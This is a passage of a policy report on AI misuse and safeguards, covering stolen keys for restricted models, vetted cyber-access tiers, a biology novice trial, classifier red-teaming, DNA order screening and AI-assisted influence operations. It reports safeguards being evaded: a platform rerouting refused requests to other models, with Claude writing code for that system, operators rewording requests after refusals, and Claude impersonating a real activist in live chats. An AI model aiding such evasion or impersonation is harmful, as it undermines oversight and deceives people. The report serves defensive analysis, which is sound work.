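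Some attackers try to gain access to restricted models. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing keys for several developers' models. It then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says they all failed. But the group could have reached the model through any supplier or tester that had access to it and weaker defences than Anthropic's.

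A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. A thief with an ordinary key for Opus 5.5 would face the safeguards that blocked all 50 attempts in Anthropic's test, but one with a Red Team customer's key might face none of those blocks. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing partners filled the 25 places allowed in the Specialized tier, about 5,000 people would have access that needs protecting.

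Anthropic has responded by making keys expire sooner. Members with Defense Access must currently replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December long-lived keys will no longer work in that tier. Under a seven-day limit, the thief who used one key for three weeks would have needed at least two more. The limit helps most when the theft was a single leak, because an attacker who is still inside the customer's network may be able to steal the replacement too.

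Other users open accounts under false pretences. Anthropic has attributed more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to operators linked to Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. Anthropic is accusing a competitor, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If it is right, bans on individual accounts would have done little to hinder operators who could open thousands. The verified tiers require much more than an ordinary sign-up, but identity checks also have weaknesses. GTG-50020 got people to complete genuine checks for other online services, then took over the verified sessions.

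### What the restrictions cost

Vetted access has helped some defenders. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. ETV Bharat notes that the figures come from only 33 reports and that organisations sorted their findings differently.

People outside the programmes may not get this help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a developer of security software complained that most prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 were blocked. Anthropic had told the developer to apply through Cursor, which did not yet accept applications. Anthropic now accepts applications through some outside platforms, but approved users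 may still be blocked by mistake.

The lower tiers do not solve the problem for people who test defences by attacking them. An independent researcher can get Anthropic's Defense Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but neither company normally lets individuals apply for the tier above. Small firms can join Anthropic's Red Team tier without formal accreditation if they have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and can document recent work. A new firm with good testers may still not qualify. Some researchers say that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without refusals, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. This disadvantage will grow if open-weight models catch up while the restrictions stay the same.

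Users who are granted access give up some privacy. Anthropic may ask individuals for a passport or similar document and a live selfie. It promises in *Identity verification on Claude* that the data stays with Anthropic and Persona, the firm that runs the check, except where the law requires disclosure. The requirement could still deter security researchers who use pseudonyms for fear of retaliation. Keeping customers' data for monitoring also creates a record of security flaws they haven't fixed, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep this data in storage they control.

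The companies also gain considerable power over who can defend themselves well. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for turning organisations away, including the legal environment they operate in and the risk that someone could force them to share access. It also called for more caution with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but a hospital could lose access to a useful defence solely because of the country it is in.

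Commercial interests complicate these decisions. Security companies cannot yet offer products that let customers prompt a model with the programme's reduced safeguards. But Anthropic sells its own code-scanning service, which can run on Mythos 5, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Tighter control of outside products may be justified, because each additional product gives attackers another way in. It also protects Anthropic from some competition, and Anthropic decides when the risk is low enough to relax the rule.

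Governments also influence who gets access. US officials help review every new applicant for Anthropic's Specialized tier, including foreign applicants. The US order that led to the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June covered only foreign users, but customers in the United States lost access too.

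## Biological weapons, laboratory skill and DNA orders

Anthropic's public Fable model restricts help with biology as well as hacking. Hacking code can do damage as soon as someone runs it, but written advice about a virus is harmless until somebody acts on it in a laboratory. A would-be attacker needs four things, and different people can make each of them harder to get:

| What the attacker needs | Why it is hard | Who can make it harder |
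|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Much of it is public, but novices struggle to find, understand and apply it | AI developers and hosts |
| Materials | Some suppliers check orders and customers | DNA suppliers, equipment makers, governments |
| Laboratory skill | It comes largely from practice | Few people, because training in biology is useful and common |
| A release that causes harm | It is a separate problem from making the agent | Police, health services, vaccine developers |

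Refusals and classifiers directly affect only the first row. A model can still help with the other rows, for example by explaining why an experiment failed. How much model safeguards matter therefore depends on whether knowledge is what potential attackers lack.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this, a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught the participants any techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant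 ones.

The five tasks used harmless materials to model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
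| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

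The result for growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it among those who attended regularly. This is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance result more likely.

A single statistical model, fitted after the trial to the data from all five tasks, estimates that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The estimated probability that access helps at all is 85.5%. For the whole core sequence of three tasks, the estimated improvement is 1.32-fold, less than the 2.9-fold that comes from multiplying the 1.42-fold improvement across the three tasks.

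The models seem to have helped most with partial progress. Their users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. But people who used the models more heavily were no more likely to complete that task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. In the DNA-assembly task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice such mistakes.

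The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain why the measured effect was small. Switching off a classifier does not remove a model's trained refusals, so the models may still have declined some questions, though the harmless tasks made this less likely. The trial therefore mainly measured how much models of that period could help a novice. It did not test how well safeguards prevent such help, and it gives no reason to think that removing them from a more capable model would be safe.

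The result may not apply to current models. Participants spent most of their time with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, since GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held people back, and people may have become better at using AI models. Hong and colleagues mention a specialised biology system that already makes fewer mistakes with sequences and laboratory instructions, and they warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

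In other respects the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials. They also did each task separately, so they did not have to use their own product from one task in the next.

### Classifiers for weapons questions

Anthropic has changed its view of its models since the trial. Its September 2026 misuse report states that evaluations clearly placed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance for its current models. Safeguards on the older models were mostly meant to stop novices recreating known weapons, while Fable 5's safeguards also restrict a wide range of dual-use research.

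Trained refusals are one of these safeguards, but Anthropic relies heavily on the constitutional classifiers introduced at the start of this report. Their "constitution" is a written description of harmful and acceptable content. Anthropic uses it to generate artificial examples of both, then trains the classifiers on those examples.

The first version checked requests and answers separately, so attackers could make each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request. This worked better but used more compute, so the researchers added a less compute-intensive check that runs first. In the final system, the linear probe described earlier does this first check and sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the combined probe and classifier.

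Paid testers tried to get past each version to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious break if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Computing cost compared with the first system | Real traffic flagged |
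|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

(The first row is a rebuilt version of the 2025 system, which is why its flag rate differs from the 0.38% mentioned earlier.)

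The cost saving is large and well established. The original system added about 23% to the cost of running Claude. If the rebuilt one costs about the same, the latest version adds less than 1%.

The improvement in security is less certain. If the final system were no better than the first, testers making 198,000 attempts would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious break. That calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but testers learn from each failure. The researchers also report that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools, found attacks on the third system that worked across the questions. The probe alone let through only about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks, but those attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

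False refusals are rare across ordinary traffic. In a December 2025 test that recorded flags without blocking anyone, the system flagged one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, which would make the false refusal rate lower. Biologists will see more false refusals than other customers because they ask about these subjects more often. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

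These tests give some evidence about whether refusals or classifiers matter more. Some of the systems protected different Claude models, but the researchers do not think this affects the comparison much, citing earlier findings that a system's strength depends mainly on its classifiers. The host's classifiers therefore probably do more than the model's own refusals to stop a persistent attacker who asks about weapons. Refusals may still be enough to stop someone who asks once and gives up.

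Even a successful attack may make the model less accurate. Two of the disguises that worked on older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A novice would struggle to tell which answers were wrong.

### What the host can and cannot tell about intent

Anthropic's September report includes five biology cases. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant to cause harm.

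In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work might help develop vaccines or produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated further partly because the application named a military research institute as the site of the work.

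The investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for an improved version of the switching system because the operator described it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later papers from the chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

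Another customer, using a different reseller, had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application proposed to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, disable part of the immune system. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic points out that the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's effect on the immune system.

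A reviewer with only the text of these two applications could reasonably treat them differently, since one proposed a more dangerous virus and the other a weaker one. But the reviewer could not tell from the text what the sponsor wants the results for, and the scientist may not know either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Asking users about their intentions or checking their identities would not have exposed that programme.

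Two other cases involved toxins with possible medical uses, and the classifiers let most of this work through by design. In one, the researcher asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. That looks suspicious, though a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results.

A partial block can still help, as it did in the remaining case. Over several weeks, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which mostly gave clerical help with planning and data. Anthropic estimates that a more capable model would have contributed substantially more. The researcher was left with weaker models, whereas the chikungunya platform could send refused requests to a competitor's model that may have been just as good.

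Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users that check their institutions and retain some of their data. The company has a commercial interest in deciding who gets its best models, but its own cases support the argument that a classifier given only the text cannot separate good uses from bad ones. Trusted access would help an established vaccine laboratory more than an independent researcher. The programmes would also need to check more than identity, because the scientists in these cases appear to have had real jobs at genuine institutions.

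Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial. Most were ordinary civilian science, so banning all of them would mainly have stopped harmless work.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a written sequence. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the supplier compares each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. These checks do not depend on where the customer got the sequence, so they apply equally to someone who used Claude, an uncensored open-weight model or a textbook.

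AI can also weaken the screening of DNA orders. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and different sequences can produce similar shapes. Design software can therefore propose proteins that might work like a known toxin but have unfamiliar sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. According to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*, they used freely available software to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems.

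| | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the repair | Thousands of variants passed undetected |
| After the repair | The systems caught 97% of the most dangerous variants and missed 3% |

The "before" figure comes from Microsoft, whose researchers led the work, and the "after" figure comes from the trade publication GlobalSpec. The size of the improvement can't be calculated from them, because the first covers all the variants and the second covers only the most dangerous. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the systems originally missed at least about 2.7% of all the variants, and possibly far more.

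The repair is still encouraging because suppliers could install it once and apply it to every customer's orders. An AI developer cannot repair every copy of an open-weight model after release. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre expects entirely new dangerous proteins to be harder to screen for than altered versions of known ones, since a database of known threats offers little to compare them with.

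Screening also fails if the attacker finds a supplier that does not screen. Companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to run voluntary checks, but many suppliers never joined. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They work for Sentinel Bio, a funder that also helped pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues.

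If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would stop a dangerous order. Someone who tried one supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting through, rising to 63% with three suppliers. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies to avoid revealing which suppliers have weak screening. Each attempt is riskier for an attacker than asking a chatbot, because a supplier that knows his name and address may report him.

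### Who has to screen

As of late 2026, the United States has the nearest thing to a national requirement. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that obliges anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms:

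- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, must test the screening systems. Under the previous rules, suppliers largely vouched for themselves.
- New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised.
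- Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with customers both inside and outside the policy may screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the rest of the American market, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine and pass them.

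*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes scientists who welcomed the policy but saw other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks some important wording is vague and that a determined person could exploit the length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not apply to benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter existing DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money for all its new duties.

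No country appears to require every DNA supplier by law to screen its orders. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* made that claim before the American policy, but that policy is an executive rule tied to funding and doesn't contradict it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. That would matter most in China, which ChinaTalk says has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, but it would not affect suppliers without American customers.

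The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening of DNA orders mandatory. The request deserves some scepticism, because another industry would bear most of the cost of reducing an AI risk. But biologists and DNA companies support it too, and the cost seems modest. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, though any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how likely a rare attack is.

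### How far better models weaken the physical obstacles

The trial strongly supports the view that physical obstacles matter most for novices. Only about 6% of participants completed three separate tasks, even with a laboratory and all the materials provided, and someone starting at home would have to do much more. If refusals and classifiers had been the main obstacle in 2025, giving people models without the classifiers should have made a much more visible difference.

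However, some apparent physical obstacles are gaps in knowledge. A better model could help with choosing materials, designing sequences and working out why an experiment failed. The DNA-assembly task was difficult partly because the models' advice was wrong, and that can change with the next release. Models will probably be slower to replace hands-on practice, but people have not been good at predicting which tasks need it. Hong and colleagues found that novices grew cells more easily than expected, even without AI, although this supposedly depends on skills learned from a teacher.

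Trained scientists already have many of the skills and much of the equipment that novices lack, so good advice may help them more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice's attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times and an expert's once in 20. If a model makes both 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it adds 0.04 percentage points to the novice's chance and 2 points to the expert's. The expert's gain per attempt is 50 times as large, so the total gain would be larger for novices only if they made more than 50 times as many attempts.

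DNA screening can stop novices and some experts, but an expert may already have legitimate access to dangerous materials, as the bird flu researcher's group probably did. In such cases, the host's restrictions are one of the few remaining obstacles, though they only slow the work if no equally good model is available elsewhere. ChinaTalk considers Chinese models worse at withholding dangerous biological information, and many of them are open-weight. Filtering biology out of the training data could make those models safer, but only if their developers choose to do it.

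Restrictions are also easier to justify here than for phishing emails because the possible harm is much greater. A classifier that stops nine in ten fraudsters prevents most of the losses they would have caused, but if it stops nine in ten people seeking a biological weapon, the tenth might still kill more people than all the fraudsters would have robbed. Both kinds of obstacle are therefore worth having even if one of them prevents most of the misuse, provided that they do not fail for the same reason. They could fail together if a model were capable enough to guide an expert past both the knowledge barrier and the DNA screen, and the protein study shows that getting past the screen with a model's help is at least conceivable.

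Hong and colleagues' trial tested older models and people without training, so it cannot settle how close current models are to this. A trial in which qualified biologists used current models for an unfamiliar but harmless task would address the disagreement more directly than another trial with novices.

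## Influence operations and the need for an audience

A biological attack needs laboratory work, and propaganda needs readers. In a covert influence operation, people try to change what the public thinks while hiding who is behind the effort. They need money and staff, something to publish, accounts to publish it from, and an audience that may or may not change its mind. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites figures for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that targeted the 2016 American election. They show how large each part of such an operation could be before language models:

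| Link in the chain | Internet Research Agency, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Money and staff | 400 people |
| Text and images | Almost 1,000 items a week at its height |
| Accounts | 470 pages, accounts and groups |
| Reach | An estimated 126 million Facebook users |
| Effect on belief | Researchers still disagree |

That is about 2.5 items a week per employee, although many of the 400 presumably did other work. One person with a language model can now produce far more, but this helps an operation only if writing was the constraint.

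### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site published invented stories among thousands of ordinary articles taken from elsewhere, and the ordinary articles made it look real. Until September 2023 its operators copied these articles almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September they used a language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One of the first included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover notes about the slant the operators wanted, such as a cynical tone towards NATO.

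Wack and colleagues knew the date of the switch, so they could compare articles from before and after it, using 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. They took that earlier level from the busier part of the period before the switch, because output had dropped in the last two months and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators also gained staff or money at the same time.

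To measure the range of topics, the researchers estimated what share *p*ᵢ of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article divides more evenly between several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Entropy measures how mixed each article is, so a site could cover all 28 topics in single-topic articles and still score zero. The change in sources is more direct evidence of a wider range. A language model could translate Russian articles and add the desired slant to mainstream ones, so the operators no longer depended on English-language outlets that already shared their views.

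For the persuasion test, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. The operators published much more after the switch without a measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

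None of this shows that DC Weekly gained readers. The study has no figures for visits to the site, and the survey participants read the articles because researchers recruited them to. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted and the rewritten news as mainly a backdrop for them. AI probably helped by making the site look like a busy newsroom, but the yacht story reached its audience through other people's followings.

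### How far operations spread

OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the American think tank Brookings. Category 1 content stays within one community on one platform. Category 2 content appears on several platforms but does not spread to real communities there. Category 3 content reaches several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 content reaches mainstream media. Categories 5 and 6 are for still wider exposure, and neither company assigned them to any operation described here.

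OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) graded three operations that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) graded a fourth operation.

| Operation | Aim | What carried the content | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Defend an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Fake Facebook news pages, comments, regional Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
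| No Bell | Praise Russia and criticise the West in Africa | Fake Facebook news pages, African news websites | Low 4 |
| Fish Food | Spread pro-Russian content from the Rybar network | Rybar's own channels, other X and Telegram accounts | High 3 |
| Tech and Tariffs | Criticise US trade and technology policy | Apparently fake X accounts | 1 |

These grades measure where content spread, not how many people read or believed it. Trolling Stone's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, while Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. Trolling Stone still got the higher grade because some of its articles appeared on news sites. No Bell placed articles on news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly an academic with a Norwegian doctorate, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists.

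Fish Food makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of audience from the effect of text. Its main user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, about 2,600 times as many as the 57 views for a tweet from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording varied, but wording probably explains little of so large a difference.

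Producing more text does not seem to make up for a missing audience. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with status reports on a large campaign against government critics. According to one report, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

Some parts of that campaign did not need a large audience because they were meant to frighten particular people. The user described operators who posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, and others who spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living activist. OpenAI could not verify most of these claims, though the fake obituary matches a 2023 news report. A threat that only its victim saw would rank low on the Breakout Scale, even if it silenced the victim.

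### Who paid for the operations

Anthropic described nine influence cases in its September 2026 report:

| Target or theme | Who ran or funded it | What carried the output | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian state-aligned operation | A local radio station, Telegram, local news outlets | 4 |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and global audiences | Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Sputnik, RIA Novosti, RT | No grade |
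| Iran's "soft war" at home and abroad | Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies | Iranian messaging apps, social media | 3 |
| The Muslim Brotherhood and Sudan | An operator linked to United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts, a front charity | 3 |
| Rural Bangladesh | One man supporting the Awami League; no outside funder found | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | 3 |
| Six continents | A French advertising agency; clients unknown | About 70 fake news sites, more than 320 X accounts | 2 |
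| Malaysian voters | A Turkish technology company selling the service | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | 2 |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition movement | The movement's own television, radio and social media | 2 |
| Kenyan politics | One marketer; client unknown | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |

States directed or supported at least four of these operations. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic worked through Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the mercenary Wagner Group reportedly created and funded in 2017. He used Claude to write scripts, employment contracts requiring loyalty to Russia, and rules for scoring staff. The station already had listeners, so the extra output had an audience. Anthropic found that operations using state media in this way had the widest genuine reach.

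The French agency, by contrast, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, rewriting the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, but most of them drew little visible engagement. Anthropic attributes this partly to catching the operation early. But the fake sites were publishing by September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers accounts it removed from December onwards, so the agency had roughly three months or more to find readers.

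Governments and parties can commission propaganda from commercial sellers, which makes the funder hard to identify. OpenAI believes that a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments probably ran Data Center Bandwagon, a campaign that blamed AI data centres for higher American electricity bills. A Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to edit sales proposals for interference in African politics. The most ambitious had an annual budget of up to $600,000 and included local agents and large public events, which cheaper posts would not replace. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out that proposal.

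AI probably made the most difference to small operators. The man in Bangladesh had a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. He produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which he could hardly have written alone. Matching videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

The companies detected all of these operations, so the low grades may not apply to operations that went undetected. A developer can see a campaign being written but usually can't follow the text once it is posted, while a platform sees the posts but may not know how they were written. Sharing information helps, as when a lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate No Bell and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. Still, a careful group running an open-weight model on its own machines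 might avoid detection by both developers and platforms, and such a group might also be better at finding an audience. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate over data centres, so outside researchers should check its account of campaigns against data centres.

### AI against expert persuaders

Most of these operations published text and hoped people would read it. Conversation gives a model more opportunity to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

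The human persuaders included the best performers from an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
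| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

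In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Donations are stronger evidence than survey answers because the money was real, though the amounts were small.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the change last.

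### Reaching someone before persuading them

These participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. The typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign that paid people at that rate would spend about £2.80 per conversation before other costs. If it didn't pay them, it would have to find people willing to discuss politics with a stranger for that long.

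Replacing an elite debater with AI increased the shift in opinion about 1.6-fold, whereas the choice of account changed the number of views on Fish Food's tweets about 2,600-fold. These figures measure different outcomes, but they suggest that most covert campaigns would gain more from a popular account than from a more persuasive writer. The AI may also lose much of its advantage in a short post, where it cannot provide 37 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for influencing large numbers of people.

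The argument that the model matters is stronger where an audience already exists. People linked to the exiled Iranian movement cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude imitate him, using about 8,400 of his posts. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they weren't talking to him. The operation did not need to attract strangers, because these people already trusted the activist. A single operator using a model can also run many such conversations at once, which a human persuader cannot.

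Chatbots have their own audience of hundreds of millions of people each week. A developer could influence opinion by deciding which positions its model will argue for, and propagandists may be able to influence what it repeats. The Pravda network is a group of Russia-linked sites that republish pro-Kremlin content. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's pages and that its content had reached popular chatbots. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. The network publishes a directory of its pages, which makes them easy for automated programs to collect.

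This route does not require propagandists to use a chatbot, so refusing their requests would not help. Developers would have to exclude the pages from training data or train models to rely on them less. Finding propaganda in an archive does not show how many users saw it in an answer, or whether it changed their minds.

### What refusals catch

Covert campaigns use a lot of ordinary political writing, which raises the same missing-context problem as phishing. Data Center Bandwagon's operators asked for comments about rising electricity costs and posted them beside links to genuine news reports. A resident with a high bill might ask for the same comment, and it might be true. The operators deceived readers by posting the comments from accounts that pretended to belong to Americans. The Kenyan operator also used the same template to advertise shops.

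Models did refuse some requests that revealed a plan to harm a particular person:

- ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.
- Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which the operator wanted in order to provoke action by the security forces.
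- After identifying a document about a Malaysian opposition politician as material for defamation, Claude refused some of the operator's requests.

The third operator negotiated milder wording and continued. In the Central African case, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead, but the refusal may still have protected the people he wanted to name.

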